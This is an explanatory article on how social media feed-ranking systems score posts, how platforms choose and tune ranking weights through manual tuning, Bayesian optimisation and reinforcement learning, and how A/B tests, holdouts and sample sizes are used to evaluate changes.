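# How social media feed-ranking systems are tuned and why platforms rarely disclose their parameters

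## How does a feed decide which post comes first?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that an app shows when a person opens it. The oldest way to order the list is chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts the person follows at the top. Most large platforms now show a ranked feed instead. Software estimates how a particular reader will react to each post, combines those estimates into a single score, and sorts the posts by score. Two people who follow the same accounts would get the same chronological feed but can get quite different ranked feeds.

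Platforms adopted ranking largely because of the volume of posts. By 2016, before Instagram began to rank, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A missed post is not always a loss, but the figure does show that some rule already determined what people saw. Narayanan points out that newest-first is also an algorithm, and accounts that already have a wide reach gain from it too. On X, formerly Twitter, people can switch between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises an experiment in which participants switched between the two.

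Unlike chronological feeds, ranked feeds usually also include posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. According to Twitter, such posts made up half of the For You feed on average in 2023.

The first ranking formulas were short enough to write on one line. Around 2010 Facebook used EdgeRank, which set each item's priority from three things: an affinity score for how much the reader would want to hear from the poster, a weight for the type of item (photos above plain text, for instance), and the item's age, which lowered its priority. Engineers wrote all of these rules by hand, including the one that calculated affinity from such things as recent contact between the two people. The feed still ran roughly newest-first, though an older post from a close friend could appear at the top.

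Machine learning then replaced EdgeRank. In a guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan uses company statements and leaked documents to reconstruct the system that Facebook introduced in 2018. A model predicted how likely a reader was to like an item, comment on it or interact with it in some other way. Facebook multiplied each prediction by a weight, added up the results and adjusted the total for affinity. The old weights for photos and text disappeared, because a model with enough data can learn that one reader prefers photos and another prefers events. Facebook's staff still set weights by hand, but now for actions, deciding, for example, how much a comment should count relative to a like.

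### One request, step by step

When a reader opens the app or refreshes the feed, the platform's servers assemble a list of posts for that reader in about a second. X's steps are the easiest to follow because the company has published code for its For You feed. X (2026) describes these steps in the documentation for its May release.

The system first loads the list of accounts the reader follows and the reader's recent engagement, meaning recorded actions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. It then fetches candidate posts, the limited set it will consider showing. One source supplies recent posts from followed accounts. In the code that X released in January 2026, this source held the last 48 hours of posts in memory, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a programmer's walkthrough. A second source searches the whole platform. It represents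 the reader and each post as a list of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the reader's.

Fetching has to be fast, so it is rough. In 2023 Twitter drew about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions. X's current system gathers a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026. On Instagram, the last stage of ranking handles a few hundred candidates per request, according to *Baseline and Incremental*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Meta. A post that the fetching step misses cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

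X then filters out duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the reader has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts with muted keywords. Filtering before scoring avoids making predictions about posts that could never appear.

A model then estimates the probability that the reader will take each of several actions on each remaining post. X's documentation lists fifteen actions. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting or following the author, but the list also includes marking a post "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The model assesses each post independently of the others, so X can store the predictions and reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests that a refresh within three minutes may reuse the same scored posts, which would explain why it often brings back much the same feed.

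The system combines the predictions into a score and then adjusts it. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and changes the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow. Other platforms make similar corrections. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on recommender systems and authenticity, describes a re-ranking stage that accounts for how posts relate to one another, so that a single creator does not fill the top of the feed. LinkedIn's ranked list passes through "additional business logic", according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

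X then checks the highest-scoring posts again, this time for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. The August code selects 50 posts and displays 35, which leaves room for some to fail the check.

Advertisements are added last. In 2023 Twitter blended them into the finished list along with suggestions of accounts to follow. If the reading in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is right, the newer code can also move ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable material. The order on the screen may then differ from the order of the scores.

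### How the score works

The central calculation is a weighted sum. For each action, the platform has chosen a ranking weight, a number that says how much the predicted action adds to a post's score or subtracts from it. The system multiplies each predicted probability by its ranking weight and adds up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

The ranking system then applies any multipliers, which are factors that scale a post's whole sum. For example, a multiplier can apply to every post from an account that the reader does not follow.

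Suppose a platform predicts only likes and replies, and weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10. These weights and the probabilities in the table are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Like term (× 1) | Reply term (× 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Post B comes first because of the reply weight, although the reader is twice as likely to like post A. At a reply weight of 5, the two posts would tie at 0.25, and below 5 post A would lead. Doubling both weights would double both scores without changing the order, so a ranking weight means little without the others.

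Multipliers and negative weights can reverse the result. If post B comes from an account that the reader does not follow, and the platform multiplies the scores of such posts by 0.7, B's score drops to 0.28 and A moves ahead. Even a very unlikely action can move a post if its weight is large enough. Suppose that, instead of the multiplier, the platform gives reports a weight of −50, and the model estimates a 0.003 chance that this reader will report B and no chance that they will report A. B then loses 0.15 and finishes at 0.25, behind A.

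The same weights can also produce different orders for different people. Suppose a second reader is three times as likely as the first to like either post, but no more likely to reply. Post A now scores 0.70 and post B 0.60, so A comes first. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

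The formula applies its weights to predicted reactions, so a weight of 10 for replies does not add ten points for every reply a post has already received. Existing reactions can still matter, because they may help the model predict the next one. Hertel and colleagues found that signals of a post's popularity remained crucial to LinkedIn's predictions even after they removed about 80% of the model's other inputs. Real probabilities tend to be much smaller than the invented ones above. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

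Working systems are more complicated than a plain sum. Some predictions are amounts, such as how many seconds a person will spend on a post, and the formula weights these too. Instagram multiplies some groups of terms together as well as adding them. It also uses one formula to fill the top of a session and another to order the bulk of the feed, so even a single app may not have a single list of ranking weights.

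*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026), a study of X's ranking system, describes predicting reactions as a forecasting task and the value placed on each reaction as "a judgment made by the platform". A platform can check its forecasts against what readers go on to do, but that record can't show whether a reply should be worth ten times as much as a like.

### Three things that people call "weights"

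Engineers and journalists use "weights" and "parameters" for several different parts of this system, so saying that a company has published or changed its weights can mean very different things.

| Term | What it does | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model parameters | Turn data about a reader and a post into predicted probabilities | Training on records of past behaviour |
| Ranking weights | Set how much each predicted action counts in the score | An edit to the platform's settings |
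| Multipliers and thresholds | Scale whole scores, or set cut-offs such as a post's maximum age | An edit to the platform's settings |

Learned model parameters far outnumber the other kinds. Twitter's 2023 ranking model had about 48 million of them, and engineers did not pick their values one by one. The model produced ten probabilities for each post, so combining them took only ten ranking weights.

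Engineers can change a ranking weight, a multiplier or a threshold in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues explain that Instagram's score is "a formula, not a learned function", so even adding a new term is a configuration change that takes hours to release and can be undone just as quickly. Changing the number on an existing term should be no harder. Deciding whether to make a change may take much longer than making it, because Instagram evaluates every such term in a live experiment.

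Twitter kept its ranking weights separate from its code because the weights needed frequent adjustment while the code stayed fairly stable, as Narayanan explains in a Knight First Amendment Institute article on the company's 2023 release. The published weights file had already changed once by the time he wrote. The frequent adjustments seem to have continued. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest code, a user named Mick counts four changes to the weight for "not interested" since August 2026.

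Learned model parameters change through training. LinkedIn's earlier ranking model trained on three weeks of feed data and then took in new interactions every day. Its replacement learns from histories covering a year of data, with up to 1,000 recent posts for each member. Daily updates change the learned parameters without anyone choosing new values. Adding a new output, such as a prediction of an action the model has never covered, takes more work because engineers need examples of that action, a training run and a test of the result.

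A platform can reorder a feed by changing either its ranking weights or the model that predicts how users will respond. If it raises the weight on replies, posts likely to draw replies move up, though each post's predicted chance of a reply does not change at first. If it retrains the model, the predictions change, which can reorder the feed even if the ranking weights stay the same.

In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan argues that a post's reach does not necessarily grow by the same factor as its score. A higher score moves a post up relative to the others competing in each reader's feed, and readers' reactions then affect where it goes next, so the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier.

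X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its system. A feature is an input to the prediction model, and X's model uses a reader's engagement history instead of inputs that engineers design. But the same documentation describes scoring steps that depend on values the model does not learn: the weighted sum, the reduction for repeated authors and the adjustment for accounts the reader does not follow.

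## Who chooses the ranking weights, and how?

Ranking weights set how much the platform values one outcome relative to another, such as how many likes a reply is worth. The platform can't derive these values from records of what readers liked, replied to or scrolled past.

Data can narrow the choice. If one set of weights produces more replies, more viewing time and fewer reports than another, the platform can discard the other. Eventually the only settings left are those where a gain on one measure means a loss on another, which economists call Pareto-optimal. *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, contains a proof that shows why elimination stops there. Suppose a model minimises a weighted sum of its errors on several objectives, and every weight is above zero. A nearby model that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest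 would have a lower sum, so no such model can exist. The argument holds for any positive weights, so it can't identify the right ones. The ratios between the weights determine which trade-off the system reaches.

A company can try to set the ratios between weights by asking which ones best serve a higher goal. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of goal. The top level is company-wide measures such as revenue or daily active users. The second is team goals, which staff measure over 6 to 12 months against a group of users who do not get the new features. The third is the measures that decide whether a change launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The fourth is the terms in the ranking formula. If a company cared only about daily users, the best weight for a reply would be a matter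 of fact, though hard to discover. But someone would still have to choose that goal, and most companies also want revenue and posts of reasonable quality.

### Setting weights by hand

The simplest way to choose weights is to try some values, look at the results and adjust. YouTube's engineers did this for the system that suggests what to watch next. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system combined these predictions by "weighted multiplication", and engineers tuned the weights manually to get the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction.

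When a formula multiplies predictions, a weight often appears as an exponent. Cao and colleagues give a simplified example that mixes multiplication and addition:

score = (1 + p(click))^α × (1 + p(long view))^β + γ × p(effective view)

The weights are α, β and γ. A higher α makes the score more sensitive to the predicted chance of a click, and a strong click prediction also increases the effect of a strong long-view prediction. These weights are harder to interpret than those in a plain sum, because setting α and γ to equal values would not make clicks and effective views equally important.

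Manual tuning is slow. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal et al., 2018) reports that a LinkedIn developer used to spend days re-estimating the weights after every significant shift in the data or change to the system. Kuaishou's live-streaming team revised and extensively tested its formula for several years, until the formula itself became a bottleneck.

Some platforms still set ranking weights by hand. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) compares its method with the formula then running on a short-video platform, where staff had set both the function and its parameters manually. In *GRADE*, another Kuaishou paper, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) also describe current weights as static and manually tuned. These papers all propose replacements, which gives the researchers reason to stress the old method's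 weaknesses. In *Learned Ranking Function*, a Google paper, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe a more automated practice at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, where people write the formula and software searches for its parameter values.

The two descriptions are compatible, because engineers often do both. Cao and colleagues explain how Kuaishou's team would collect millions of past recommendations, each with the model's predictions and a record of what the viewer did. Software then tried different values of α, β and γ and graded each combination:

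grade = 2 × (ranking accuracy for clicks) + 5 × (ranking accuracy for long views) + …

Ranking accuracy here means how reliably the score puts items that a viewer acted on above items that the viewer ignored. The software could find the α, β and γ with the highest grade, but the grade itself depended on human judgement, because people chose the 2 and the 5 in it from "expert knowledge" of what mattered to the business. A setting that did well on old records could do worse than expected with live users, so engineers made further adjustments by hand.

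### Fitting weights to return visits and survey answers

A platform can also derive the weights from an outcome it values. It could ask a sample of readers whether particular posts were worth their time, then set the weights on likes, replies and viewing time so that the weighted sum best matches their answers. Or it could look for the weights that bring the most people back the following month.

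Platforms have found it difficult to choose weights that increase return visits. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms, and found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can test only a small share of the possible weights. Estimates from existing records are more precise but biased. People who write many comments may return often because they already like the app, in which case showing everyone more posts that attract comments would not make others return.

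Workshop participants did agree that actions taking more time, effort or intent usually deserve more weight if the goal is retention. A long comment would count more than a short one, for example, and a bookmark more than a view. Consistent with this, YouTube reported that when it switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

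Pinterest looks for early signs that someone will return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, with at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model to predict from a single day's behaviour who would become a regular user. Given one person who did and one who did not, the model scored the first higher 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

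When Pinterest's team controlled for how many posts each person had seen, clicks went from a good sign to a bad one, while saving posts and exploring from one post to related ones remained good signs. These are correlations, so Pinterest used them to select candidates for live tests.

The system then combines its predictions of the chosen signs in a weighted sum. Pinterest tunes the weights outside the prediction model with HyperOPT, a program that searches for good settings, and staff choose weights that hold immediate engagement steady while improving measures of retention. This rule reflects a decision about how to trade engagement against retention, and a company willing to lose some immediate engagement could arrive at different weights from the same data.

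Average results can hide a setting that works badly for some users, as one of Pinterest's tests showed. The team added a penalty for posts that people were likely to open and leave within a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement worsened among less active users. The team cut the threshold to half a second for those users, then retuned the weight. In a month-long test of the new version, total time spent rose by 0.35%, and the trend in active users was positive for both groups.

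Companies rarely publish the weights they choose, but *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) gives one ratio for Pinterest's related-posts feed. In the best setting, a predicted return to a saved post had 1.27 times the weight of a predicted save. The team judged each setting mainly by how often people saved or revisited one of the top three recommendations, an offline measure that Pinterest has found tends to match the results of its live experiments.

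Surveys can capture things that clicks miss, such as whether someone who liked a photograph of a singer at an awards show cares about the singer, the show or the dress. Platforms survey a random sample of people, so the answers also depend less on the small group who produce most likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. Few people see any given question, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. The predictions are weak, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers.

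Using a survey also requires judgement, because the predicted answer usually becomes another term in the formula and someone has to choose its weight. The wording matters too, as participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes the reader angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

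A team comparing two reply weights would learn almost nothing from asking people about their lives or their overall satisfaction with the platform. Most ranking changes affect that satisfaction too little for a test to detect reliably, and effects on well-being or political polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

### Quality signals and the length of a test

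Many platforms also give weight to quality scores, which rate a post independently of who sees it. A classifier might score posts for spam or clickbait, or paid raters might judge how informative they are. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a positive weight on quality "often significantly increases long-term retention", even though it can reduce engagement at first.

Two public cases support this, and in both the early effect later reversed. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube engineers lowered the scores of videos that a classifier had labelled "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison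 group.

A team that judged either change after two weeks would have concluded that quality signals reduced activity on the platform. Any automatic method that learns from two-week tests would tend to set the quality weight too low. The public evidence is thin, since the Facebook results come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and the YouTube result comes from an executive quoted in another book. Workshop participants generally agreed with the finding, but much of their evidence remains private. The evidence for surveys about individual posts is weaker still. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

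### Searching for weights with live experiments

Once a team has settled on a goal, it can search for weights through A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of the feed. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten weights with three possible values each make 59,049 settings, and one test may take a week or longer, according to Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018). Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests by using the results so far to choose what to try next:

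1. The team selects the weights to vary, a range for each, an outcome to maximise and limits on other outcomes. It might maximise comments between friends, for example, provided that viewing time does not fall.
2. Software generates a first batch of settings spread across the ranges. Each setting goes to its own random slice of users.
3. Software fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a statistical stand-in for the live system that estimates how any untested setting would perform and how uncertain the estimate is.
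4. Software picks the untested settings with the most promise, given both the estimates and the limits.
5. The team tests those settings on users, adds the results to the data and returns to step 3. When the budget for tests runs out, it adopts the best setting that it has tried live.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. A common way of expressing the link between two settings, x and x′, is:

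covariance = τ² × exp(−½ × Σ ((xⱼ − x′ⱼ) / ℓⱼ)²)

Here xⱼ is the value of weight j, and τ² reflects how much results vary overall. The length ℓⱼ is how far weight j can move before a test at the old value is little help in predicting results at the new one. The software estimates τ and each ℓⱼ from the results.

For step 4, Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, use a rule based on expected improvement. The rule scores a setting by averaging how much it might beat the best permitted setting so far, counting any outcome that does worse or breaks a limit as zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best setting so far gains 1.0%. The surrogate predicts with near certainty that setting P would gain 1.2%, so P's expected improvement is 0.2 percentage points. Setting Q has even odds of gaining 2.0% or losing 1.0%. Its average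 gain is only 0.5%, but the team can keep its current setting if Q fails, so Q's expected improvement is half of 1.0, or 0.5 points. The software tries Q first. If Q also had a 70% chance of breaking a limit, whatever its gain, its expected improvement would drop to 0.15 points and the software would try P first.

LinkedIn applied the method to its feed. Agarwal and colleagues combined the feed's goals into a single utility function, modelled it as a Gaussian process over the adjustable parameters and searched for the values that maximised it. They evaluated the method with offline simulations and A/B tests, and LinkedIn had fully deployed it by the time they published. They reported that it had "completely eliminated the laborious manual tuning", although people still had to choose the utility function. Two years later, *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*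 (Varela and Li, 2020) described an automated system for tuning one of the main parameters in the feed's model.

At Facebook, Letham and Bakshy worked on tuning what they call the value model, all the weights and rules that turn predictions into a score. It had too many parameters to tune with live tests alone, since a single test can need millions of users. To get more data, they built a simulator that replayed past sessions with different weights and used Facebook's existing prediction models to estimate how people would have reacted. For instance, if a new setting would have put different posts at the top, the simulator added up the predicted comments on those posts.

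The simulator was too biased to replace live tests. It tended to overstate the size of effects, and its errors grew as settings moved further from the ones in use. One likely reason is that it did not model people's limited time and attention well. Letham and Bakshy therefore used a surrogate that learned from both simulated and live results, and from how the two were related.

The study covered 11 experiments, each of which tuned between 10 and 20 parameters. Each experiment began with 20 live tests and 100 simulated ones and measured nine outcomes, for a total of 99. For most outcomes, a surrogate model fitted only to the live tests predicted little better than the average result would have. When the simulated tests were added, the model made useful predictions for most outcomes.

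One search adjusted 13 parameters and set limits on three outcomes. Most of the first 20 settings tested on live users broke at least one limit, and none of the rest beat the existing setting, which staff had tuned by hand. In each of two further rounds, the software proposed 30 settings, ran them through the simulator and tested the most promising on live users. After 40 live and 160 simulated tests in total, it had found significantly better settings. Four other searches, each with 40 to 50 live tests, also found large improvements.

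The last round of the 13-parameter search made its gains by moving closer to the limits. The final weights therefore depended partly on how much of one outcome the team was willing to risk for another. A looser limit could have led to different weights, even with the same software and users.

### Weights that differ for each reader

The methods described so far usually produce one set of weights for everyone. Several newer systems calculate the trade-off separately for each reader, or even each request. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward over time.

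Kuaishou has published much of the research on choosing ranking weights. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a system trained to shorten the time between a user's sessions, in effect making people open the app more often. Cai and colleagues reported consistent gains in retention and daily users after the system launched in the Kuaishou app. Hong and colleagues' method compares groups of candidate weights and learns from which do better, aiming to fit the weights to each user's intent.

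*SaFRO* (2026), which deals with short-video search, gives the calculation for one such system:

score = Σ wⱼ × log(1 + sⱼ)

Each sⱼ is a predicted value for one objective, and the logarithm stops objectives with large numbers from dominating the others. The formula is much like an ordinary weighted sum, except that a trained policy generates a new set of weights, w, for each combination of user and query. Those weights apply to every video in that request and can change in the next. *UMRE* (2025) describes another personalised method, which improved every interaction measure in a live test on a short-video platform with over 400 million users.

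YouTube went further and replaced the formula. Its earlier system used one that engineers had tuned by Bayesian optimisation. Wu and colleagues' replacement consists of small neural networks with roughly 10,000 learned parameters, trained on the past few days of viewing. For a single objective, it orders videos by:

score = p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

The fraction is the chance that a person who acts on a video clicks it instead of abandoning the list. Lift is the predicted satisfaction over time if the person clicks, minus the predicted satisfaction if they leave. Leaving has some value because the person may find something good elsewhere on YouTube. When the team set that value to zero, satisfaction from the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the whole platform fell by 0.46%.

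The first version of the new system raised YouTube's main satisfaction measure by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.38%. A later version also updated the weights on secondary goals automatically during training, which kept the trade-off steadier. The same change to the model's design moved one secondary measure by 13.15% under fixed weights but only 1.46% under automatically updated weights. Engineers still used live experiments to tune settings such as the constraint weights.

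Cao and colleagues' system for Kuaishou's live streams also does without the formula. A neural network computes the score directly from information about the viewer and the stream and from the detailed internal data behind the ranking model's predictions. Weights still appear in training, where they determine how much an error on clicks counts relative to an error on likes or long views. If a trial model beats the current one on every objective, it becomes the new standard. Otherwise, the software slightly raises the weight on the objective with the largest gap and tries again.

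In four live tests, the number of users who clicked on a stream rose by 0.5% to 1.7%. Highly active viewers who preferred to watch inside live rooms also saw 2.2% fewer streams, while moderately active viewers who usually watched from outside saw 6.4% more. The rule for adjusting the weights set no targets for groups of viewers.

Kuaishou's most recent system handles two stages of ranking together. The early stage cuts about 500 videos to a smaller set, and the later stage orders that set. In *UniRec*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the two stages would agree if they used the same weights. They gave the later stage a simple formula, with weights of 1.5 for clicks, 2.0 for likes and 3.0 for long views, then tried many combinations of weights in the early stage on 10,000 requests. The combination that agreed best with the later stage differed from the later stage's own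 weights. The two stages consider different sets of videos and make predictions of different quality, so identical weights can produce different orders.

Kong and colleagues replaced the formulas at both stages with learned models. In a live test on 5% of traffic, total watch time was 0.675% higher in the ninth week and the number of active users was 0.189% higher, and Kuaishou then adopted the system in full. Longer videos collect more watch time simply because they are long, so the models learned to promote them as a group. Without a correction, videos of five minutes or more gained 25% in the final ranking. Here too, people had to decide that this shift was a fault. The team corrected it by comparing videos only with others of similar length, which reduced the gain to 3.2%.

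### What remains of a single weight

Some large platforms still have ranking weights they could publish. Pinterest's 2026 system uses a weighted sum, and Wang and colleagues explain that keeping the weights outside the model makes it easier to add new predictions and enforce product constraints. Instagram also uses formulas. But a short list of weights would often be incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues say a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms or adjustments that depend on context. In 2021, for instance, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to raise political posts in the feed.

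Personalised weights pose a harder problem, because an average can mislead. In the earlier example, post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and post B has chances of 0.10 and 0.03. Suppose a like always counts 1, while a reply counts 10 for half of readers and 2 for the rest. The first group sees B first, because B scores 0.40 and A scores 0.30. The second group sees A first, because A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.16. The average reply weight is 6, which puts B ahead by 0.28 to 0.26, so anyone working from the published average would get the order wrong for half the readers.

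A learned combining model has no fixed weight per action to average. Kuaishou could publish its training goals and weights, but nobody could calculate a post's score from those alone. It could also publish how closely the final order follows each prediction. Cao and colleagues measured this for their new system and the formula it replaced. They described the order of importance as exactly the same, but in their figures likes and follows, which are almost tied, change places. Such figures describe how a trained model behaved over a particular period, and further training can shift them.

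## How is a change tested before everyone gets it?

A platform usually tries a new ranking weight on a small random share of users first, whether an engineer guessed the weight or software found it. It compares their behavior with that of users on the old feed, then decides whether to launch the change. Most ranking changes move the main measures by less than 1%. Use of an app can vary by more than that from one day to the next, so a team that switched everyone at once and watched the totals couldn't tell what the change had done.

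### From an idea to a launch

Suppose a team wants more conversation and proposes raising the reply weight from 5 to 10. In the earlier example, this would break the tie between posts A and B in favour of B, which is more likely to get a reply.

The team can start with an offline replay, which uses stored requests that include the system's predictions for each candidate post. The replay recalculates the scores with the new weight and compares the resulting order with the original. It takes few resources, puts no user at risk and shows how much of the feed would move. It can also expose obvious faults, such as one account filling the first screen. But the platform has no record of how users would have reacted to posts they never saw. Model predictions can stand in for those reactions, though the effects Facebook simulated this way tended to be too large.

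Engineers also run software tests, which check only that the code does what they intended. Mick noted in December 2026 that when X changed which replies its spam labels skip, it rewrote a test that had required the opposite behavior a week earlier.

The team then runs an A/B test, in which each account stays on either the old weight or the new one throughout. Beforehand, it names the measure it hopes to raise, here replies per person, and the guardrail metrics that the change must not worsen. These might include time spent, daily users, reports, blocks, advertising revenue and loading time.

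A rise in activity isn't enough reason to launch a change. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked more advertisements. The researchers recommended tracking how often people come back. A feed has the same problem, since more replies could mean better conversations or more arguments.

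Guardrails also produce false alarms. If a team checks 20 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, a change with no effect has a 64% chance of appearing to move at least one of them. Teams can demand stronger evidence on secondary measures or repeat the test.

Then people review the results. If replies rise by 2% and time spent falls by 0.1%, someone has to decide whether the extra replies are worth the drop in time spent. Setting the original weight required the same judgement, but without these measurements.

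An approved change usually reaches users gradually. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), who worked on LinkedIn's experiments, describe four phases in *SQR*. A small share of users gets the change first, which limits the damage if it is bad. The team then moves to the split that gives the most precise comparison, normally half and half when there are only two versions. Next, it increases the share further to check that the servers can cope. Finally, if a long-term question remains, a small group stays on the old version after everyone else has moved.

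Engineers can control these steps with switches in the code. On November 19, 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left the feature switched off. By early December, its system was checking those labels for the top 200 posts it might show a reader. Mick could not confirm that the labels already affected scores, because the last switch is not in the public code. A feature in the public code may therefore be live for everyone, on trial with a few people or not running at all.

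A holdout is a small group of users who stay on the old version after everyone else gets the change. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one as a holdout for ranking as a whole. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) later used this group to measure which politicians' posts spread further because of ranking. X's August 2026 code can also withhold particular posts from particular readers. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it assigns each pairing of a post and a reader to one of 100 stable groups, and X can choose what percentage of pairings to withhold, which is set to zero in the published code.

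Holdouts can also measure the combined effect of many launches. Adding up the gains from separate tests tends to overstate the total, as Lee and Shen (2018) of Airbnb explain in *Winner's Curse*. Teams launch the changes that tested well, and some of those tested well by luck. Comparison with a group that has received none of the changes gives a fairer estimate of the total.

### How many people a test needs

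People differ enormously in how much they use an app. One person may spend two minutes a day on it and another two hours, and chance will put slightly more heavy users in one group than the other. To detect a small effect, a test needs enough people for these differences to average out. For two groups of equal size, the standard calculation is:

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change to detect)²

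The standard deviation measures how much people vary. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a change with no effect would produce a false positive one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five.

Suppose the measure is time spent, its standard deviation equals its mean, and the team wants to detect a change of 0.13%. The ratio in the last bracket is then 1 ÷ 0.0013, or about 769. Its square is about 592,000, and multiplying by 2 × 2.8² gives about 9.3 million people in each group. Because the ratio is squared, halving the change to detect quadruples the number of people:

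| Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 48,000 |
| 0.5% | 630,000 |
| 0.13% | 9.3 million |
| 0.05% | 63 million |

A test can therefore be large enough to measure its target but far too small to check its guardrails. With a million people in each group, a measured fall of 0.13% in time spent would have a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.41% to a gain of 0.15%. A careless reviewer might record "no significant change", although the true loss could plausibly be three times as large as measured. With 9.3 million in each group, the interval would run from a loss of 0.22% to a loss of 0.04%. The team would know that time spent had fallen, but could not rule out a loss greater than a 0.2% limit.

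Platforms can run a test with fewer people by using what they already know about each person. Someone who spent two hours a day on the app last month will probably do so again, whichever feed they get, so analysts can subtract the part of this month's use that last month's use predicts. If the correlation between the two months is ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, the test above needs about 4.7 million people per group instead of 9.3 million. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) introduced this method in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* and cut the variance of Bing's measures by about half.

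### When one group affects the other

This arithmetic assumes that changing one person's feed has no effect on anyone in the other group. Such effects, which statisticians call interference, are usually present on a social network. If a new weight makes people reply more, many of their replies will go to people on the old feed, who may then post more themselves.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a person's activity rises by *a* when their own feed changes, and by up to *b* when their friends' feeds change, in proportion to the share of friends affected:

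effect = a × (own feed changed: 1 or 0) + b × (share of friends whose feeds changed)

Launching the new feed to everyone has an effect of *a* + *b*. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups have about the same share of friends on the new feed, so *b* cancels when the team subtracts one group's result from the other's, leaving only *a*. If *a* is 0.5% and *b* is 1.0%, the test will show a gain of 0.5%, while a full launch would bring 1.5%. Adding more users makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

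Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a platform tests a boost for half of its authors, and their posts gain views by displacing posts by the other half. Each boosted author gains five views and each of the others loses five. The test shows a difference of ten views per author, but boosting everyone would not change total views.

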